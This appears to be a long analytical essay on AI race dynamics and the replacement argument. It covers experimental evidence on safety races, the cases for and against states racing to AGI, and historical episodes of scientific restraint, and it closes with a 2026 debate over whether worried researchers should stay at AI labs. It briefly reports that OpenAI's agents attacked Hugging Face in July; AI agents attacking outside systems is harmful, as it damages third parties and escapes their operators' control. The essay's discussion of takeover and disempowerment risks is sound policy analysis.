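The researchers had publicly registered two main predictions, and both failed. They expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but participants chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time in both groups. (The figure was 64 per cent in the 10 per cent group, which they added later.) They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they would play, but these attitudes made no clear difference.

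The size of the prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, they tie and earn 59 units each. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins outright. Even in the 90 per cent group, one Unsafe choice in nine means only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so that player can expect to earn about 99 units. In every group, a player could therefore expect to earn more by being slightly less careful than a careful rival. The same incentive lowers safety step by step in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

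The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from analyses the researchers did not plan in advance. When both players had chosen Safe in a round, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with leaders more likely to choose it again.

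The players' tendency to copy their rivals was easier to detect. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe more than doubled if the rival had done so in the previous round. People would behave this way if they treated the race as a stag hunt and took each Unsafe choice as a sign that more would follow. But when the researchers allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimate was less than half as large and just missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Since a setback hurt only the winner, the experiment cannot show whether people would take the same risks with other people's safety.

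Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency, monitoring and credible commitments could relieve the pressure to match an unsafe rival. For that, a worried developer needs to know how careful its rivals are. This differs from the information that made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' study, where teams cut corners when they learned how capable their rivals were. It may be hard to reveal one without the other, because an inspector who checks a company's precautions will probably also see how advanced its models are.

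Scientists competing for real rewards also seem to rush. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which are rare in science. Hill and Stein found that the proteins that looked most important in advance attracted the most competition, and scientists completed their structures faster but to a lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that competition caused much of the drop in quality and that important proteins are not simply harder to study.

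So the most important protein structures got the least care. Other biologists can improve a poor structure later, at some cost, but nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it. The same haste could therefore do more lasting damage in AI.

### The case for racing between states

The best reason a government can give for racing is the safer-hands version of the replacement argument, that a rival's lead would be worse than the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lay out this view in *Against racing to AGI* before criticizing it. Its supporters assume that AGI could be built soon, and that it would bring a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power for one country to dominate all the others. They also assume that a country's security depends on who gets this power, and that a rival is already racing or soon will be. If so, a democracy that holds back could leave the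 world under a dictatorship with unbeatable weapons and total surveillance, perhaps permanently.

The argument has influential supporters. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, nine years after Altman used almost the same phrase in his email to Musk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that racing could also make AI safer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) recounts his claim that a country with "a healthy lead" could use part of that lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

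Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. When every team's capability is public, a leading team that is twice as far ahead is twice as careful. But in the model, the lead is a matter of luck. If two countries both speed up to gain a lead, they may stay just as close together and reach the dangerous stage sooner.

### The case against

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race would harm the winner too. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Many safety tests are useful only if somebody is willing to stop when a system fails, and developers in a race are unwilling to stop. Even a perfect method of making AI systems obey their owners would not prevent owners from misusing them, rivals from starting a war, or societies from gradually handing over power to machines. Laws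 and treaties take time, and a technical breakthrough does little to speed them up.

Winning the race may also bring less than racers think. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate the others, and a lead is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security generally rates two or three on a five-level scale, on which only level five would keep out a determined, well-funded state. A country that races could therefore build a dangerous system that its rival then steals. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so a large lead also looks unlikely unless AI systems begin to improve themselves very quickly.

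Rendall and colleagues add that a race could start a war. A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack its rival's data centres first, or let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's partly automatic "dead hand" system is a precedent for the latter. They admit that the danger of a preventive attack is limited for now, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and most politicians still regard superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) as science fiction. But that could change if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves.

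They also doubt that a country in the lead would use its advantage as Aschenbrenner hoped. His plan requires China not to attack while the United States pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms. It also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, but they write that the Trump administration has promised "global AI dominance" and shown little interest in whether superintelligence would do what people want. And a monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in Washington as well as in Beijing. These objections are strong, but they mainly show that racing is a bad bet, not that a Chinese monopoly would be harmless.

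Much therefore depends on whether China is racing. Both papers give reasons to doubt it, citing research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that American companies and officials had largely created the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. This evidence concerns public statements and spending, so it can't rule out a secret programme. But governments can also overestimate a rival's efforts, as the Allies did when they raced Germany to build the atomic bomb.

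Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument in four payoff tables, beginning with a prisoner's dilemma and ending with a stag hunt. The scores below are for one country, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

| What the scores take into account | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Also the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
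| Also doubts that a lead brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The argument depends mostly on its last step. In the third row, a country still never does worse by racing, since it scores the same if its rival holds back and more if its rival races. If the rival holds back, holding back too becomes the better choice only when mutual restraint is worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach that ranking by assuming that countries would use the time to cooperate on safety and that this would ease tensions between them. That is plausible, but a government that expects no such cooperation has no reason to accept the last row.

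Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and partly because rivals can be discouraged. States could agree on limits and inspect one another's data centres, which are large enough to be relatively easy to find. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a harsher method, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure about this proposal, because a mistaken attack could lead to nuclear war and because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers do without huge data centres.

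Rendall and colleagues favour giving safety research away, which a country can do alone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. They describe this kind of sharing as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because if one country learns how to control advanced AI and publishes the method, the others will probably adopt it. Sharing the method would make sense even if the rival were certain to race, because a country that lost would be safer if the winner could control the AI it had built.

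## What happened when scientists held back?

Scientists have held back from dangerous work several times, and in some of these cases nobody else did it for years. In others, the plan to hold back failed because one party refused to join or a government overruled its advisers. These cases are a rough test of the "if I don't, someone else will" argument outside the laboratory, because historians can often find out who else could have done the work and whether they did.

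### Szilard's plea for secrecy

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split releases more than one new neutron, a chain reaction can follow, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was studying the same question. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he suggested English, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if they found the extra neutrons.

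Joliot did not reply. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructed the events from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first asked him for secrecy. By mid-March the Paris and Columbia teams had separately found that fission releases neutrons. German troops then invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and a few days later Fermi gave in to Szilard and Edward Teller and asked an American journal to hold back Columbia's papers.

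Szilard and his friends devised a scheme that accommodated scientists' wish to be first. Physicists would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but delay printing, and laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts. But in early April Joliot cabled, "my opinion is to publish now", and the scheme collapsed.

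Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. He also relied on a form of the replacement argument. He and his colleagues believed that physicists everywhere were working on the problem, so they expected others to publish first if they waited. They could then lose the credit, as well as the money for research on nuclear power. According to Weart, only one other group was doing a similar experiment. That was the group at Columbia, which had offered to wait for Joliot.

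He had some excuse for not realising this. Fermi had written to him in February without mentioning secrecy, and the proposal seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. A news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington laboratory had already published the same discovery. After his refusal, his team published an estimate on 22 April of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). This prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, so the failure of Szilard's plan helped to start official nuclear research in Germany, the country he feared.

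American physicists agreed on secrecy in 1940, as German armies were overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee held back sensitive papers but promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. No government official took part. Researchers at Berkeley had already published one important discovery in June because they had not seen its connection with bombs. The protests that followed helped Breit win support.

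Fermi's team had meanwhile measured carbon's absorption of neutrons and found that it was very low. Graphite, a form of carbon, could therefore slow neutrons in a reactor and help keep a chain reaction going. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he complied after a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him too. German scientists made their own measurement later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

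Nobody can say how many months the secrecy delayed Germany, but the episode is good evidence that a rival does not always make the same discovery soon afterwards. It is weaker evidence that scientists can leave a technology alone, because Fermi and Szilard stopped publishing but continued the research and built the reactor.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he thought that only an Allied bomb could stop Germany from using one. In a passage quoted in *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005), he wrote that he never expected the Allies to drop it, even on Germany. By late 1944 it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. Rotblat asked permission to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

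In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, Rotblat asked why others had stayed, since many of them had also joined because of Germany. The most frequent answer was scientific curiosity. These scientists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. But he thought most scientists were not troubled by moral scruples.

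Rotblat's colleagues had in effect told themselves that Germany would build the bomb if they did not. If that had been their only reason, they should have reconsidered when it turned out to be false. Rotblat did, but most of the others found new reasons to continue.

His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb seven months later. Thousands of people were working on it, and the difficult early research was largely done. He also couldn't influence them by example, because security officers forbade him to tell colleagues why he was leaving. The officers had compiled a file that falsely accused him of planning to give the secret to the Soviet Union, and they imposed the ban even though they admitted the file was worthless. He had to say he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

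Rotblat had more influence outside the project. He moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists together to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation. But forty years after leaving the project, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would resist joining in a similar situation.

### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

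After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American physicists and politicians wanted an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Robert Oppenheimer chaired, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against it. The eight members present thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, and that only the difficulty of delivering such a bomb would limit its power. They also recommended making more material for ordinary atomic bombs, so their restraint did not extend to nuclear weapons in general.

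The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six, including Oppenheimer, favoured an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb. They hoped to set an example, and argued that if the Soviet Union built one anyway, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted a conditional commitment, in which the United States would invite other nations to pledge not to build it. A test explosion would probably reveal any cheating.

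President Truman rejected the committee's advice on 31 January 1950, after a seven-minute meeting. According to a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" and, when his advisers nodded, said that in that case there was no choice. He did not ask whether the Soviet Union would build the bomb as soon if America waited, or whether it might agree not to build it.

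The Soviet Union was already working on a hydrogen bomb when the committee met. Its government had ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate one sixteen months earlier, on 10 June 1948, as German Goncharov describes in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*. The spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied American design ideas, which Soviet leaders took as a sign that the Americans might be making great progress. The Americans were not, because those ideas later proved unworkable. Each government sped up its work partly because of what it believed about the other.

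Within four days of Truman's decision, the Soviet leadership had discussed how to speed up its own programme, and by the end of February it had ordered a bomb with the power of a million tons of TNT, according to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*. The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of a different design in August 1953 and one comparable to the American type in November 1955.

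American restraint might have delayed the Soviet hydrogen bomb but probably would not have prevented it. In 1948, Andrei Sakharov independently conceived the design that the Soviets tested in 1953. But Soviet physicists were still pursuing an unworkable design for the larger bomb until early 1954, when an enormous American test convinced them that a workable one existed. They discovered its principle within about two months. David Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996), likewise concludes that Truman's decision and the American tests made the Soviet effort more urgent.

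It is harder to believe that Stalin would have followed an American example of restraint. Sakharov later thought Stalin would have seen it as a trick or a weakness to exploit. Soviet scientists also had little say over the weapon. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs, excerpted on sakharov.space, that its use "would lie entirely outside our control", because Party and military leaders would make the decisions.

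Fermi and Rabi's proposal depended less on trust. The United States had detected the first Soviet atomic test from far away, so a ban on testing hydrogen bombs would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil. Nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it. The New York Review of Books essay calls the proposal a missed opportunity, though its author thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he was given. Nobody explained Fermi and Rabi's third option to him. Secrecy limited the debate to a few people, and the committee left the lobbying to its opponents. The essay also cites the weapons physicist Herbert York, who concluded that the United States could have waited for a Soviet test and still had plenty of time to catch up.

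### The recombinant DNA pause

Biologists had more success with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in laboratory rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment after other biologists worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people.

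Soon afterwards Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer developed a simple method that many laboratories could use. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first kind would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would have introduced DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The scientists calling for the pause were therefore among those best placed to do the work.

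Dozens of laboratories in several countries could have ignored the call to pause, but none is known to have done so. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the research, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded.

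Most of the work therefore stopped for only about seven months. In 1978, a company that Boyer co-founded announced that it had produced human insulin in bacteria, so the pause did not delay the technology for long. The feared infections never appeared, and the authorities relaxed the rules within a few years. Scientists had probably overestimated the danger, but they did not know that in 1974, and they gave up little by checking.

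The pause was easier to accept because it was short, covered only certain experiments, and led to a meeting to decide how to resume. Funding bodies could also enforce the rules that followed. In a 2008 article in *Nature*, Berg pointed out that most of the scientists in the 1970s also had the advantage of working for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. Asilomar is therefore a better example for university researchers than for researchers at companies competing to sell a product.

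### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to make them resistant to HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. A third child from the experiment was born later. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit on gene editing had stated that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited children until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

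He Jiankui used the replacement argument himself, saying that if he did not create gene-edited babies, somebody else somewhere would. Many people could have, because the editing tool, CRISPR, was cheap and fertility clinics around the world knew how to implant embryos. Yet strikingly few tried. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. By late 2025 nobody else had produced a confirmed gene-edited baby.

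This counts against He's prediction, although his experiment may have discouraged others from trying. Scientists condemned it almost unanimously. His data suggested that the edits did not match the natural mutation that protects against HIV and had not reached every cell. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Without his example, another scientist might have tried by now. But if a scandal and a prison sentence can stop everyone else for seven years, the technology was not bound to arrive at any particular time.

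The norm failed to protect the three children, because the punishment came after they were born. One scientist who overrated the benefits was enough to break it, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. The norm may also be weakening. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among the backers of Preventive, a start-up researching embryo editing. The company said it would not proceed unless it could show the method was safe, but it could still give other researchers a new reason to expect that somebody will go ahead.

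### Mirror life

In December 2024, scientists warned against creating mirror life, trying to stop a technology before anybody could build it. Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. A *mirror bacterium* would be made of the opposite forms. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and kill on an enormous scale.

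In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, an article in the journal *Science*, 38 scientists described this danger and recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Some of them had worked towards making such organisms, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped trying to develop a mirror cell after discussing the risks with other specialists. The warning was more credible because these scientists were abandoning their own projects.

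The scientists who warned against creating mirror bacteria estimated that the technology was at least a decade away, so no one can yet measure how much their restraint has delayed it. Building them would require several difficult advances, and only a few laboratories have the necessary skills. The warning has since gained support. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, and in January 2026 the scientists who set the Doomsday Clock included mirror life among the dangers they considered.

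Researchers still disagree about where to stop. Individual mirror molecules can't reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome could help produce mirror proteins cheaply, but building one would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. A ban on the final organism alone would let many groups get close to it, while a much earlier limit would stop useful research. Restraint has been easy so far because hardly anyone has had to give up a product.

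### Are these cases hand-picked?

In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argued that restraint is much more common than people in AI tend to assume. Her examples included human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and genetically modified food. AI Impacts, the research group she co-founded, collects similar cases of "resisted technological temptations", which are technologies that people seemed to have strong reasons to develop but chose not to pursue, or pursued much more slowly than they could have.

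Anyone who looks for cases of restraint will find some, so a list of them can't show how often restraint works. To learn that, we would need to count all the technologies that people had reason to fear and see how many they built anyway. This would be very difficult because abandoned technologies leave few traces. A project that a worried scientist quietly dropped would be missing from both the list and the count, so we could overestimate or underestimate how often restraint works.

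Hand-picked cases are enough to refute the claim that somebody will always build whatever is possible, since one real exception disproves it. They do not show that AI will be another exception. A company that says others will build a dangerous system may be right, even though people have held back from cloning humans.

A sceptic can also argue that people resisted these technologies only because there was no money in them. Nobody can sell a mirror bacterium, and Grace allowed that some weapons people have given up might not be useful. But the argument is hard to apply to her example of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that she says kills 500,000 people a year. A successful vaccine would surely have found buyers, yet American regulators in effect banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s.

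A ban can also be the cause of low profits rather than the result. Wealthy parents might pay a great deal for edited embryos, but a clinic can't easily earn money from a procedure that could send its doctors to prison. This argument is weaker when a product already has millions of customers, because their money helps its makers resist a ban. Restraint can also do great harm. In the vaccine example, regulators may have blocked a treatment that would have saved many lives.

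### How frontier AI compares

The cases differ in several conditions that might explain why restraint held or failed.

| Case | Who could go ahead | Could others see it? | Penalty for going ahead | Expected gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on fission, 1939 | two teams | yes, in journals | none | credit, funding for nuclear power | failed within weeks |
| Publishing on fission, 1940 | a few American laboratories | yes, through journal editors | editors could refuse to print | credit | held, after one leak |
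| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | two governments | only when tested | none | military power | failed |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | dozens of laboratories | partly, through papers and grants | disapproval, later loss of funding | credit, later medicines | held for seven months, then became rules |
| Gene-edited babies | many laboratories and clinics | seldom before birth | prison in some countries | credit, possible fees | one known breach |
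| Mirror life | a few laboratories, all years away | partly, through papers and grants | disapproval, possible loss of funding | credit, some medicines | held so far |

Restraint is easier when few groups can do the work, because fewer people can break an agreement, but that isn't enough. Restraint failed with two groups in 1939 and 1949, and mostly held among the many laboratories that could have edited embryos. Each of those laboratories must have been very unlikely to go ahead, which suggests that the norm and the penalties were strong.

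Only a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, can train the most capable AI models, so an agreement to hold back would need few signatures. But downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, according to Epoch AI. An agreement among the leaders would therefore not hold for long unless it also covered the developers close behind them.

High cost also makes restraint both easier and harder. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which keeps out amateurs and gives governments something they can control. Recombinant DNA research was cheap by comparison, and a biologist could have broken the pause in an ordinary laboratory. But AI companies have borrowed or raised huge sums to pay for their chips, and their investors expect a return, whereas a biologist who postponed an experiment in 1974 had no such debts.

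A large AI data centre is hard to hide, but an outsider can't easily tell whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Fermi and Rabi counted on the fact that a country would have to test a hydrogen bomb before relying on it, and that the test would be unmistakable. AI development has no equivalent test, and a company can train a powerful system and use it internally without announcing it. Academic journals also can't control the flow of results as they did in 1940, because companies decide what to publish and anyone can put a paper or a model online.

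The lack of a shared norm is a larger obstacle. Biologists nearly all thought that He Jiankui had acted wrongly, but AI researchers disagree about whether training a more capable model is reckless, harmless or a duty, and many admire the people who do it best. In 1940 American physicists accepted secrecy after a war had made the danger obvious to nearly everyone. A serious AI accident might make the danger of AI as obvious, but by then it could be too late to prevent the worst harm.

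AI developers face weaker penalties than He did. Existing laws mostly require companies to test their systems and report on them, and do not forbid anyone to train a model because it would be too capable. The pauses that companies announced in 2026 were voluntary. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so a public funding body cannot restrain them by withdrawing grants, as the National Institutes of Health could. Governments could impose penalties, and this would be easier than policing thousands of fertility clinics because the chips are expensive and concentrated.

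The biggest difference between AI and the cases where restraint held is profit. Mirror life has no customers, and recombinant DNA had almost none in 1974. AI companies already earn large revenues, and governments expect military advantages, so AI resembles the hydrogen bomb more than the biological examples. A pause might have a better chance if it covered only the most dangerous systems and let companies keep selling their existing models. The biologists at Asilomar did something similar when they resumed most of their experiments but continued to rule out a few.

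## Should a researcher who fears the outcome stay at an AI company?

A researcher who fears what AI may do usually has a better case for staying in a safety job than in a capabilities job. In either job, the case depends heavily on whether her company is really more careful than the rivals that would otherwise lead. AI researchers and writers debated this publicly in late 2026, after one researcher left Anthropic and a senior colleague agreed with him but stayed.

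### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and most computationally demanding stage of training a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought their researchers saw the danger but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

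Coxon rejected both versions of the replacement argument. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He argued that a private company should not start such a gamble, and that anyone who did choose it would need to be extraordinarily confident that there was no better option. He also asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was being built anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions.

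His complaint was mostly about the future. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He expected that to change, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he gave up money to say this. But his warning is a prediction about incentives, much like the one Andy Matuschak made about Anthropic's founding essay, and an outsider could have made it.

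Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (*alignment* means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". These are one man's estimates. Someone who shares them can consistently stay to work on alignment, as Hubinger does, because somebody has to look for the missing plan. Helping the company reach superintelligence sooner is harder to reconcile with those estimates.

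Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon acknowledged his resignation would not slow the race by itself. If it had an effect, it was through publicity. His post drew more than 125 million views, whereas Joseph Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

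Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* describes Coxon's resignation as the latest trigger for the industry's change of tone. However, Amodei's essay did not mention Coxon, according to Savage Minds' *Counterfeit Righteousness*, a hostile commentary on it. Amodei did discuss a July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another Anthropic employee, Jon Benton, had quit about a week before Coxon and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". Nobody can tell how much Coxon contributed to the change in tone, though he clearly prompted Hubinger's admission.

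### Alexander's case for keeping a fallback

Scott Alexander made the most debated defence of staying in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community", and said AI safety worked like that. He pointed out that people worried about safety had founded the best AI companies, and that two of the biggest safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI.

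By early November 2026 he had published *Against SURA* on the forum LessWrong. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", Alexander's name for a view he thought was spreading among people who worry about AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, quotes his definition in a long reply. It has three parts:

1. Companies that take the alignment problem seriously must stop, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
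2. Employees of those companies who take it seriously should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
3. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever they expect other countries to do.

Alexander's first choice, which he called Plan A, was a global pause that included governments. But he thought it probably would not happen, and that a large share of the cases in which humanity survives would come from everything else, which he called Plan C. Under Plan C, the outcome depends on whether the leading companies take alignment seriously and have enough of a lead to work on it. If the worried companies stop and the worried employees leave, the least worried take the lead. SURA therefore gives up Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A, and Alexander doubted that it would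 improve them.

Alexander's argument is the safer-hands version of the replacement argument, and an important improvement on Altman's. Altman assumed in 2015 that nobody could stop AI, whereas Alexander wants people to try to stop it and asks what they should do if they fail.

The weakest premise in the case for staying is that a careful company could use its lead to prevent disaster. In an exchange that Mowshowitz abridges, Alexander estimated that "a really good" version of this fallback had a better than 90 per cent chance of working. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander explained that he put the overall chance of disaster at 25 per cent, and at a little less than half of that if the fallback was much better than he expected in real life. The 90 per cent figure therefore assumes a favourable case and gives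 less support to the race that companies are actually running.

### How much would stopping have to achieve?

The disagreement is partly about quantities that few of the participants stated. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause if the careful company carries on, and *G* the risk of catastrophe if there is such a pause. Without a global pause, let *L* be the risk if the careful company stays in the lead and *W* the higher risk if it steps back. Stepping back reduces the total risk only if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than

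(1 − *p*) × (*W* − *L*) / (*W* − *G*).

The table applies this formula with invented values of 10 per cent for *p*, 5 per cent for *G* and 25 per cent for *L*.

| Step | Risk if no global pause follows (*W*) | Rise in the chance of a global pause needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The company stops for good | 35% | 30 percentage points |
| The company pauses, then resumes if nobody follows | 26% | about 4.3 points |
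| One employee leaves | 25.01% | about 0.045 points |

Alexander's objection is strong in the first row, because few people would expect one company's exit to raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 40 per cent. It is much weaker in the other rows, because a step that does little harm if it fails doesn't have to achieve much. The result also depends on how much safer the careful company is. If its lead reduces the risk only from 35 to 34 per cent, stopping for good would need to raise the chance of a pause by only 3 points. People who think alignment is almost hopeless under racing conditions therefore have good reason to favour stopping, while those who trust the leading company have good reason to stay.

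Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, defended a step like the one in the second row. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objected that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea, and said Alexander had admitted this deep in his own essay. Irving disputed the premise that a company that stops alone must stay stopped while others overtake it.

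In his version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped capabilities research. The pause could cover only its largest training runs, or also small experiments meant to make models more capable. The company defines the pause in terms of its own teams, which is easier than negotiating a definition with everyone else, and offers to adapt the definition later with other companies and countries. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If others do not pause in response, it resumes training.

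Irving also denied that companies would find it easier to promise a conditional pause than simply to pause. To keep such a promise, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they will respond, which companies tend not to do. His own plan has the same problem when the company must decide whether to resume. But a company that has already paused does not train while it waits for clear evidence, whereas one that has only promised to pause keeps training. Investors in the paused company, though, would press it to decide quickly that no rival had followed.

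### What one departure adds

Mowshowitz mainly disputed the premise that each resignation weakens the fallback, Plan C. He agreed that Plan C would suffer if every worried person left the industry. But he thought a few more people leaving and raising the alarm could help or hurt it, and would probably help in reasonable cases. He considered it obvious that such departures help raise awareness. He accepted what he called Alexander's strongest point, that people should support a global pause while preparing for its failure.

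An employee making her own decision is right to consider only the effect of her own departure. That approach is less helpful for someone who gives the same advice to a thousand employees, because a thousand small losses could add up to the large one that Alexander fears. The twentieth resignation is also unlikely to get as much publicity as Coxon's.

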